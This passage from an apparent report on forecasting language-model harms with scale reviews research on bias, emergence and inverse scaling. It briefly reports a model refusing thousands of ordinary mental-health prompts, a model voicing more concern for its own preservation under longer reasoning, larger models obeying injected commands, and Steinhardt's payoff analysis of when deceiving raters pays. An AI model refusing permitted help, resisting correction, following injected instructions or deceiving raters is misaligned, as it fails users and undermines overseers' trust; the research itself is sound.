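Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep a text's meaning fixed and change only the signs of who wrote it. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,019 tweets in African American English, which other researchers had translated into Standardized American English. In one pair, neither text mentions race, but the tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the translation has "I am" instead of "I be".

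The method has four steps:

1. Put a tweet into a frame such as: A person who says "…" tends to be.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each of 37 adjectives as the next word, among them "intelligent", "lazy" and "loyal".
3. Do the same with the translated tweet.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and average it over all the pairs.

For an adjective x, this gives

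q(x) = average of log [ p(x | African American English) / p(x | Standardized American English) ]

A positive q(x) means the model links the adjective more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues then split the adjectives into those that Americans applied to Black people in a 1933 survey, such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and the rest. The strength of the stereotype is the average q of the 1933 adjectives minus the average q of the others. A strength of 0.187, the highest among the models they compared by size, means switching to African American English raised the probability of the 1933 adjectives by about 21% relative to the others.

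They tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results were broadly consistent when they varied the frame nine ways and when they repeated the tests with 2,000 unmatched tweets in each dialect, which they included because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. Further checks indicated that a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard grammar, could not adequately explain the stereotypes.

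The models' associations were closest to the human stereotypes of 1933, but even more negative. When the researchers mentioned Black people explicitly, the same models mostly produced far more positive adjectives. GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant" for Black people, and "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant" for speakers of the dialect.

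Dialect also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical scenarios. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In mock trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When choosing between life imprisonment and death, they chose death for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure the models' prejudice and do not estimate actual verdicts.

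In the third part of the study, Hofmann and colleagues test whether larger models have less of this prejudice. They report that larger models were better at predicting text in African American English and had weaker open stereotypes, but stronger hidden ones. The results for individual models are less consistent than this overall trend. This table compares the smallest and largest version in each family. "Open" means prompts that name race, "hidden" means prompts that only use dialect, and a negative number means that the model favours the non-stereotypical adjectives.

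| Family | Parameters | Hidden stereotype | Open stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 120 million → 1.6 billion | 0.087 → 0.089 | 0.044 → 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 130 million → 360 million | 0.118 → 0.166 | −0.058 → −0.090 |
| T5 | 60 million → 2.8 billion | 0.005 → 0.113 | 0.088 → −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 180 billion | 0.187 | −0.119 |

Hidden prejudice grew with size in T5 and RoBERTa and stayed flat in GPT-2 across a thirteenfold increase. A RoBERTa model with 360 million parameters had a much stronger stereotype than a GPT-2 model more than four times its size, so the family mattered at least as much as the number of parameters. The top of the trend rests on a single model, GPT-3.5, which also differs from the others in having had training on human feedback. (OpenAI's interface did not give the probabilities that the size comparison needed for GPT-4.)

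In the mock trials, the difference between the dialects doesn't consistently grow with model size either. The difference in conviction rates appears to grow, at 4 points for GPT-2, 12 for RoBERTa, 18 for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4, but the difference in death sentences was 10 points for GPT-2, 11 for GPT-3.5 and 4 for GPT-4.

The data firmly support the claim that larger models did not have less hidden prejudice. This is useful to a forecaster because people usually expected the opposite. Larger models understand the dialect better, and that seemed likely to bring fairer treatment.

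Training with human feedback also improved the open stereotypes but had little effect on the hidden ones. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the open stereotypes improved from −0.22 to 1.05, while the hidden ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The strength of the hidden stereotypes did not change significantly either. They attribute this to developers and raters recognizing and removing open racism, while hardly anyone checked for prejudice against a dialect. If so, a developer's results on bias tests can improve year after year while a harm that the tests don't cover stays the same.

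The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Developers have changed their training methods a lot since then, so only rerunning the test would show whether these numbers hold for a 2026 model.

### Judging people singly or against each other

Models can also show open prejudice when a question gives no evidence for any answer. If a story mentions a man and a woman at a meeting and the question is which of them is the secretary, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Consistently choosing one sex on such questions reveals a bias. BIG-bench, a large collaborative set of language-model tests from 2022, found that social bias typically increased with model size in ambiguous contexts like this one, and that a suitable prompt could reduce it. Other studies found less bias in larger models, and the disagreement lasted for years.

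Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, trace much of it to the form of the question. They rewrote existing bias tests in two versions. For example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the isolated version, the model has to say yes or no to Mary and, separately, to James. In the comparative version, it has to choose between them. Neither version includes any information about who would teach better.

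They measure bias by the parity gap:

PG = average of [ P(+) − P(−) ]

Here P(+) is how often the model favours one target, such as the man or the stereotypical option, and P(−) is how often it favours the other. The average covers all test items. If a model picks James in 80% of its answers and Mary in 20%, the gap is 0.6. If it says yes to James 70% of the time and yes to Mary 68% of the time, the gap is 0.02. The researchers presented each choice in both orders and collected 25 answers to every prompt.

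The results for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters are typical. These are the sizes of its parity gaps for gender, with the isolated figures derived from the differences that the paper reports.

| Test | What the model has to judge | Isolated | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Which association is unusual | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| RedditBias | Which association is unusual | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| BBQ | Who fits a description, without evidence | 0.02 | 0.26 |
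| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get an advantage | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Who probably wrote a toxic sentence | 0.22 | 0.95 |

On most of the tests, bias is close to zero when the model judges people one at a time. The exceptions are StereoSet and the toxicity test. When the model has to choose between people, bias becomes large on nearly all of the tests. The difference between these two versions of the tests disappears if the context gives enough information to settle the question.

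Marcuzzi and colleagues then tested whether the gap grows with model size. They took 12 models from families that come in at least two sizes and calculated the correlation between the number of parameters and the gap. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. With only 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 for chance to be an unlikely explanation by the usual standard.

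In the comparative version, the correlations for gender were 0.69 on StereoSet, 0.71 on RedditBias and 0.82 on DiscrimEvalGen. Across gender, race and religion on the five tests, all 15 correlations were positive and 9 were significant. In the isolated version, only 1 of the 15 was significant. On BBQ, the test closest to the BIG-bench finding, the correlations for the three categories were positive (0.20, 0.41 and 0.49), but none was significant. Within a model family, the larger model also usually had the larger gap on BBQ.

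This is the best evidence that a bias in current language models grows with size, since it covers several model families and recent models. Growth in this bias may not mean growing harm to minorities, for several reasons.

The correlation uses the size of the gap and ignores its direction. The models favoured women over men on DiscrimEvalGen, which has the strongest trend, and blamed men on the toxicity test. A larger gap on either test means more unequal treatment, but not more harm to the group that has historically been treated worse.

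On StereoSet and RedditBias, the models rated the anti-stereotypical association as more unusual. Larger models capture more accurately which associations are common in text, so their scores may rise partly because they better reflect what people tend to write. This can still cause harm in a product, but it's different from a preference about how to treat someone.

A forced choice also exaggerates slight leanings, because a model that always picks the option it very slightly favors has a parity gap of 1. The formula in the face audits turned a tiny difference in similarity into a confident label in the same way. A small model can have a gap of zero just by always picking option A, because the researchers swap the order of the options. If larger models are better at answering according to content, their gaps will rise even if their underlying associations are no stronger.

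Reasoning also affected the gaps, which shrank when the researchers replaced the default instruction to reason step by step with a demand for an immediate answer. The gap for OpenAI's open model with 120 billion parameters fell from 0.65 to 0.00 on StereoSet and from 0.77 to 0.00 on RedditBias. Marcuzzi and colleagues suspect that larger models have larger gaps partly because they reason better and so arrive at their preference more consistently. If they are right, parameter count is only a proxy for reasoning ability, and a small model that reasons well could have the same problem.

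They also added the option "Prefer not to answer". On BBQ, the models chose it 80% to almost 100% of the time. Marcuzzi and colleagues warn against reading this as fairness, because the remaining answers were often still skewed. They are right about the underlying preference, but the refusals matter a great deal for a forecast of harm. Llama 3.1 declined 92.6% of the BBQ questions and had a gap of 0.14 on the other 7.4%. Averaged over all the questions, its net gap was about 0.01, compared with 0.26 when it had to choose. On StereoSet, the option made almost no difference because the model hardly ever chose it.

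The same model can be nearly even-handed in one product and sharply biased in another. A recruiter will see little bias when asking it to assess candidates one at a time, but a lot when asking it to pick between two similar candidates. Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend testing models with comparisons but using single judgements in practice where possible. They studied only models with public weights, so it is unclear how the trend continues in the largest commercial systems.

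### Flat and mixed results

Tests that imitate real uses show much less of a trend. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, assembled 12 datasets from areas such as medicine, law, recruitment, education and translation, and sorted them by how serious a biased answer would be. They gave each model a fairness score, on which higher is better. For three Llama models of different sizes, the averages were:

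| Seriousness of harm | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (medicine, law, recruitment, mental health) | 45.7 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Moderate (education, recommendation, translation) | 37.7 | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| Mild (summaries, chatbots) | 41.0 | 52.7 | 55.0 |

As model size increased, fairness stayed flat for the most severe harms, rose and then fell for the middle category, and improved for the least severe. (The paper's scores for the individual datasets put the 3-billion model nearer 42 on severe harms, which doesn't change the overall pattern much.) The drop in the middle category comes from an average of only three datasets, on which the models' scores vary widely. On education, for example, they were 0.20, 0.87 and 0.43. The largest model also belongs to an earlier release, Llama 3.1, while the other two are Llama 3.2, so size is not the only difference.

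Some of the low scores come from refusals rather than prejudice in the ordinary sense. The 3-billion-parameter model refused more than 6,200 prompts in a mental-health test, often when the text contained words such as "minor" or "teenager". Mekky and colleagues counted the empty answers as unfair, which is defensible because teenagers would get no help. But a change in safety training could shift these scores abruptly, so a forecaster would be wrong to expect them to follow a smooth curve of learned bias.

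HALF also shows how a weak model can look fair. On a test with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Llama models had the smallest differences between groups but by far the worst classification scores, at 12% to 25%. The commercial models scored 46% to 60%, and their differences between groups were three to four times as large. As in the experiment on predicting reoffending, the models' bias was predictable from their ability. A company that expects its next model to become useful to judges should also expect the model's errors to start falling unevenly across groups at about the same time.

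In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested four families of models that take both images and text, with between 4 billion and 109 billion parameters. The tasks were questions with right answers, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or whether the person in a photograph has wavy hair, and they compared results across groups defined by age, skin type, gender or race. The large models were more accurate on average but still had gaps between groups, and size correlated only weakly with improvements in fairness. Design and training method typically made more difference than size.

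This result doesn't support the view that scale fixes the problem or that scale makes it worse. It also fits Marcuzzi and colleagues' finding that the form of the question matters. When a picture or text contains the answer, a better model can rely on that instead of a stereotype.

### Does each gain bring a new harm?

Across all these measures, making a model larger or giving it more data did not remove bias. Every study found bias in the largest models it examined. Bias grew with scale on some measures but not on others. The claim that it grows is best supported where the model has to choose without evidence and where developers weren't testing for the prejudice. It is least supported where the question has a right answer or where the prejudice was already widely known.

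Some gains in scale bring no new harm, which contradicts the stronger hypothesis that every gain does. The follow-up audit of face labelling covered eight groups, defined by race and gender. We can count a harm once "criminal" is the top label for a quarter of a group's faces. When the data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the large model crossed that threshold for six groups. The two small models crossed it for none, and they fell back below it for Asian men in both models and Black women in one. They also became more likely to label people of every group as human beings, so they improved without any new harm on this test.

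Even in the large model, the number of harms found depends on which labels one counts. For Black, Latino and Asian men, the label "suspicious person" fell below a quarter while "criminal" rose above it. Counting only the rise in "criminal" gives a new harm for each of these groups, but with both changes counted, one harm replaced another.

The weaker claim that gains in scale often bring new harms may well be true, but these studies can't show how often this happens. Researchers choose tests where they expect to find bias, and they rarely report the harms that disappeared. Forecasters can use three more specific findings. Hidden dialect prejudice did not fall as models grew. Forced comparisons between groups became more lopsided. In the face audits, the same increase in data reduced a harm in small models but worsened it in a larger one, so extrapolating from the small models would have predicted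 the wrong direction.

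## Extending a harm's own curve to larger models

The most direct way to forecast a harm is to measure it in small models and extend the curve to a larger one. Developers already do this with loss. According to Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, OpenAI predicted a key measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. The same procedure for a harm has four steps:

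1. Choose a measure of the harm and the level that counts as its onset.
2. Score several models that differ in scale and in as little else as possible.
3. Fit a formula to the scores.
4. Extend the formula until it reaches the chosen level, and give a range for the onset as well as a best estimate.

Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters gives an insulting answer to 0.5% of test questions, one with 4 billion to 1%, and one with 16 billion to 2%. The rate doubles whenever the size quadruples, so

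h(N) = 0.5% × N^0.5

where N is the number of parameters in billions. If the onset is a rate of 5%, the formula puts it at 100 billion parameters. Three measurements can't fix the exponent exactly. If it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a curve that starts from the 16-billion model reaches 5% somewhere between about 75 billion and 160 billion.

That range allows for uncertainty about the curve's slope but not its shape. The formula must eventually fail, because it predicts rates above 100% beyond 40 trillion parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which levels off below 100%, fits the same three points almost perfectly. It puts the 5% onset at 104 billion parameters, close to the first formula's estimate, but it reaches 50% at about 35 trillion parameters rather than 10 trillion. The choice of formula therefore matters much more far from the data than close to it. A forecaster can test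 the shape by leaving out the largest of the small models and predicting its score from the others, though this only checks a short extension.

### Sudden jumps

Some curves give no warning of a sharp rise at larger sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. A forecaster with results from only the smaller models would have drawn a nearly flat line and predicted that the largest would also do badly. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

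The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody can predict it just by extending the smaller models' scores. Bowman compares investing in a larger model to buying a mystery box, and points to the 202 tasks in BIG-bench, on which performance may rise gradually, rise abruptly, stay level, fall or fluctuate as models grow.

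Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Most of these tests give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting all k steps right is

accuracy ≈ p^k

The loss on a single token is −ln p, so a smooth fall in loss produces a smooth rise in p. Raising p to a high power turns that smooth rise into something that looks like a jump. Take a model that is reciting a ten-digit phone number from its training data:

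| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The GPT-3 results look much less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. If every sum had a four-digit answer and the model got each digit right independently, 8% accuracy on whole answers would correspond to about 53% per digit, and 80% to about 95%.

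Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions, since a test with 100 questions can't detect a success rate of 0.1%. With enough questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires the answer to match exactly and one that gives a point only if the model's most probable option is correct.

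This convincingly explains many jumps in test scores, but some harms are all-or-nothing. A phone number exposes its owner only if every digit is correct. The people whose numbers leak would experience the sudden rise in the table's right-hand column, however smooth the left-hand column is.

The finding is still useful to a forecaster, who could see the chance per digit rise from 0.50 to 0.70 while leaks were still rare. But someone must already have thought of the harm, written a test for it and recorded the probabilities as well as the final scores. According to Bowman, people seem to have discovered only after training that GPT-3 could learn practical tasks from a few examples, and they discovered that it could reason step by step only months after its wide release. A different scoring rule would not have helped, because nobody had scored these abilities earlier. Many harms also have no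 single correct string of tokens to track. A model can insult someone in countless ways, so a forecaster can learn little about the total probability of an insult from the probability of any particular one.

Even a forecaster with the right probabilities may struggle to predict scores on multiple-choice tests, which include many tests of bias. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the computing power used to train them. On one science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by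 the total for all the options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

Wrong answers make multiple-choice scores hard to forecast. Suppose that, as a model grows, the probability of the right option rises from 2% to 4% and that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%. The right answer has become twice as likely, but the model now picks the wrong one. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting both probabilities. The same applies to a bias test that makes a model choose between a man and a woman, and to the face audits with their eight labels. The researchers also found that a Brier score, which measures squared error and so avoids all-or-nothing marking, did not restore the lost predictability, so smooth scoring is not enough to make a harm forecastable.

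*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists object that the work on scoring doesn't fully explain emergence away. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not all. In some experiments, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. In such cases, a forecaster could at best give the odds that a run will produce the ability.

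### Curves that change direction

A smooth curve can also mislead if it turns round. The best-known evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Contestants submitted 99 entries, and the organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training took between 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. Some of these models were private, so contestants couldn't tailor a task to their quirks. Eleven entries won $5,000 each. The organisers suspect four causes:

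| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | A typical mistake by larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text or habits override the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when told to end on "heavy" |
| Imitation of unwanted patterns in the training text | Modus Tollens | Rejecting a valid argument that people also tend to get wrong |
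| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown | Choosing "dog" when asked what a beagle is not |
| Correct but misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | Approving a terrible bet because it happened to win |

Small models often do better on these tasks only because they are too weak to make the mistake. On NeQA, which adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions, small models answer roughly at random. Many larger models can answer the original question but overlook the "not", so they score below chance.

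Most of these tasks are puzzles rather than harms, and the organisers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many entries didn't show real-world consequences well enough. But the causes also apply to harms. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the growth of toxicity, and of social bias in ambiguous contexts, to models imitating their training text. One part of Memo Trap showed that a model relying on memorised text can reproduce racist segregation laws even when the prompt asks for positive statements. Because the contest offered prizes for finding such trends, its results don't indicate how common they are.

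*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a larger Google model with up to 540 billion parameters, and found that performance on six of them fell and then recovered as the model grew. McKenzie and colleagues count seven, but add that on three of those the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. More trends reversed with GPT-4. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen through three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% in GPT-4. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 scored below chance.

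The causes give some idea of which curves will recover. A model that confuses an easy task with a harder one should improve once it can do the harder one, and a model that follows misleading examples should improve once it can work out the real task from the instructions. McKenzie and colleagues are less sure what will happen when a model imitates its training text or relies on memorised phrases, because training keeps rewarding both. Toxicity and stereotypes are cases of imitation, so a forecaster has little reason to expect them to start falling at some larger size.

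Curves can also turn for the worse, which is more dangerous because a forecast based on small models would predict steady progress. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved until training reached about 10^21 operations, as models learned the basic task. Beyond that it got worse, because larger models increasingly obeyed the commands.

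Adding more measurements does not fully solve the problem. McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic models at 15 points during training. On Resisting Correction, which asks a model to copy a sentence without fixing its errors, the largest model's performance fell, rose and fell again within a single training run.

Post-training can also change how a harm varies with model size, so a curve fitted to models straight after pretraining may not apply to the products people use. Performance on Resisting Correction declined more steeply with size in two families of models trained on human ratings, even though this training is supposed to make models follow instructions. On other tests, such as those measuring how often models repeat common misconceptions, similar training has reversed a decline in performance with size.

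### When longer reasoning is the scale that matters

All these curves plot a harm against the size of a model or the computing power used to train it. Models that reason before they answer can also be scaled by having them generate more reasoning text, which a company can do without changing the model. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse.

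One of their tasks is a very easy counting problem. The prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, and includes as many as five irrelevant statements about probability. The model must say how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

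The researchers varied the length of the model's reasoning in two ways. In one version they told the model how much to reason. In the other they let it decide, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. The second version is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since a model may write more because it is already confused. R1's collapse appeared only in that version. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

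Models did hardly any worse on the winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, or on standard arithmetic tests, when they reasoned for longer. A task that exposes a problem with larger models can therefore miss a problem with longer reasoning, so a forecaster needs separate curves for model size and reasoning length. Problems with longer reasoning also appear outside counting tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer, and the gaps that Marcuzzi and colleagues measured in forced choices between groups grew when models reasoned step by step.

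Longer reasoning affects how predictable the mistakes are too. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the part of the error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The share of error due to variance rose as reasoning got longer in every current model and task tested. As models in one family grew to 32 billion parameters, their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on hard ones, though the second trend was less clear.

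A forecaster who collects one answer per question could mistake variation between a model's answers to the same question for a trend. Collecting several answers per question gives a better estimate of the average rate of bad answers, but the forecaster still can't predict which user will get one.

### Forecasts that have worked better

Memorisation is probably the best case for extending a harm's own curve. McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the amount of training text a model could reproduce rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its size. A tenfold increase in size led the model to memorise roughly 19% more of the data. Models also memorise passages that appear many times in the training data far more readily than passages that appear once. Memorisation suits forecasting because the developer can check any output against the training text, and because the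 score counts many passages, so sudden changes in a few of them hardly affect the total.

Predicting which passages a model will memorise is harder than predicting how many. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, using smaller models and partly trained versions of the large one. The large model usually memorised the passages that a small model had memorised, but it also memorised many that the small models had not. A correct forecast of the total doesn't help someone whose address is in the training data, and they can take little reassurance from a small model that hasn't memorised it.

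Researchers have also tried to forecast an ability before it shows up in ordinary tests. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task they could not yet do. Such training lowers the model size at which the ability first appears. The researchers fitted a curve to how that size changed with the amount of extra training data, then used the curve to estimate the size at which the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times more computing power would have the ability.

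This does address the problem of the flat line, but four times is a short distance. The largest GPT-3 model had more than thirteen times as many parameters as the one that scored 8% on three-digit addition. The researchers also tested the method on benchmarks of ability, such as school mathematics, and not on harms. Extra training can show that a model is close to being able to do something, but not its propensity, meaning how often it would do it unprompted, which many harms depend on.

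A scaling law from 2025 instead forecasts how fair a large model could be. In American employment law, a worker can challenge a hiring system that disadvantages a protected group. If the employer shows that the system serves a business need, the worker must prove that a less discriminatory system could have met that need. For an AI system, this seems to require training a rival model, which few workers could afford. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to prove it.

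Cen and colleagues measure fairness by the gap between groups in how often the model makes a favourable decision, and performance by the model's loss. For models of a given size, plotting the lowest achievable loss at each gap produces a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier can become fairer only if its loss rises, while a model above it can become fairer without raising its loss. They derived a formula for how the frontier moves as models and datasets grow. Someone can fit the formula to as few as seven small models and use it to predict the frontier at the size of the contested model.

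Suppose the employer's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 12 percentage points. If the extended frontier shows that a model of that size could reach the same loss with a gap of 5 points, a less discriminatory alternative should exist. The formula is an upper bound, so the best achievable loss should be no higher than the value it gives. This makes the formula better evidence that a fairer model is possible than that one is impossible.

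The method may well be useful because it needs only a small sample of the training data and estimates of model and dataset size. But its experiments used synthetic data, and the formula covers only one definition of fairness and one measure of performance. The method also can't forecast how much a developer's next model will discriminate, because the developer could build one far above the frontier. The curve only shows how much of the resulting harm was avoidable.

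### A bias that appeared partway through training

Partly trained models can be used to forecast a harm in finished ones only if the harm develops steadily during training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a case where it didn't, based on tests of versions of Pythia-6.9b saved during training. Pythia-6.9b is a public research model with 6.9 billion parameters. Each test sentence mentions two workers, one in a stereotypically male job and one in a stereotypically female job, and includes a pronoun that clearly refers to one of them. The model has to state the gender of one worker, choosing from "male", "female" and "not specified".

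For about the first 80,000 training steps, the model did about equally well when the answer was "male" and when it was "female". Performance then diverged as the model became better and more confident at predicting "male". Measures of its general language ability did not show this change. Stopping at 80,000 steps would have lowered accuracy by only 1.7% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It would also have made the model 92.5% fairer by the researchers' measure, which compares how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer for each gender.

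This complicates the argument that jumps are produced by crude scoring, because crude scoring can also hide a sudden harm. Patel and colleagues saw the change by using probabilities, as critics of all-or-nothing scores recommend. An older measure, which records only whether the model picks the stereotypical answer, barely moved at 80,000 steps.

A forecaster who had extended the curve from the first 80,000 steps would have predicted a fairly even-handed model, and would not have seen the problem in the loss or general ability either. However, the evidence comes from only one family of research models and one dataset, which covers two genders and American job stereotypes. Stopping early might also have left the model worse in some way that nobody measured. The practical lesson for developers is to run bias tests throughout training, which takes little compute compared with the training itself.

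### Anticipating a harm when there is no curve

If no model has shown the harm yet, there is no curve to extend. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, proposed two rules for this situation in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023). First, if an ability would help a model lower its training loss, it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. Second, as models grow and train on more and better data, complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones.

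The first rule fits several abilities that had already appeared. For example, some training text contains arithmetic, so a model that can add predicts that text better. The second rule covers step-by-step reasoning, which helped only very large models and made small ones worse because of errors in their intermediate steps. These explanations came after the fact, as Steinhardt acknowledges.

He then used the rules to anticipate deception, by which he means misleading the people who rate a model's answers because doing so earns an equal or better rating. The definition requires no intent. Suppose that raters give an honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer 6.5 if they don't notice, and a deceptive answer 1 if they do. If q is the chance that the deception goes unnoticed, deceiving pays when

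6.5q + 1(1 − q) > 6

which means when q is above about 0.91. Training would discourage a model that could fool raters 90% of the time from trying, and encourage one that could do so 92% of the time. Deception could therefore be almost absent in one model and common in a slightly better one. Steinhardt adds that the change would be less abrupt in practice, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others.

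The rules help forecasters decide what to test by directing attention to harms that training rewards. These harms include prejudice as well as deception, because imitating prejudiced text lowers the loss. A forecaster could have used the first rule to suspect hidden dialect prejudice before anyone had measured it.

But the first rule covers many abilities, since learning almost any regularity in human writing would help lower the loss. Nobody can tell how often the rule gives a false alarm without a count of its failed predictions. Steinhardt also acknowledges that an ability may never appear, because the loss may stop falling, a model may reach a low loss in another way, or its design may prevent the ability.

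Neither rule predicts when a harm will begin. In the deception example, the forecaster knows that the threshold is 91% but not which model will reach it. Predicting that would require a curve of how often models can fool their raters, and the rules are meant for cases where no such curve exists. In an earlier commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt estimated that new abilities take between six months and five years to go from their first signs to being everywhere. That is a tenfold range, and the estimate only helps once somebody has noticed the first signs.

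## Dating a harm from scaling curves on other benchmarks

Far more models have published scores for mathematics and programming than for any particular harm. A forecaster with only a few measurements of a harm can try to borrow the longer record of these other benchmarks, in three steps:

1. Compress each model's results on many benchmarks into a capability score.
2. Fit the harm as an S-shaped function of that score.
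3. Project the best models' score forward in time, and read off the date when the fitted curve passes the level that counts as the onset.

Model size is an imperfect way to compare models from different developers, so the first two steps replace it with a score. The third step adds a calendar date.

### One score from many benchmarks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They compressed the results with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most, then a second weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining differences as possible, and so on.

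The first of these sums, which is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second leaned towards mathematics and code, and the third towards programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers describe a model almost as well as the full set of results. The method then uses three formulas:

B(i,m) ≈ γ(i)·S(m)

S(m) ≈ θ(f)·log C(m) + ν(f)

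E(m) ≈ h·σ(β·S(m) + α)

B(i,m) is the result of model m on benchmark i, and S(m) is the model's capability score, here the three numbers. C(m) is the computing power used to train the model, and f is the model's family. E(m) is the model's error rate on the task being forecast. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, and h is its ceiling, which came out as 1 in most of the experiments. The other letters are fitted constants.

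The second formula assumes that all families share the same few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into them. Within each family, the first component did rise almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. A forecaster who has a model's benchmark results can skip this formula, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developer keeps secret how much computing power it used.

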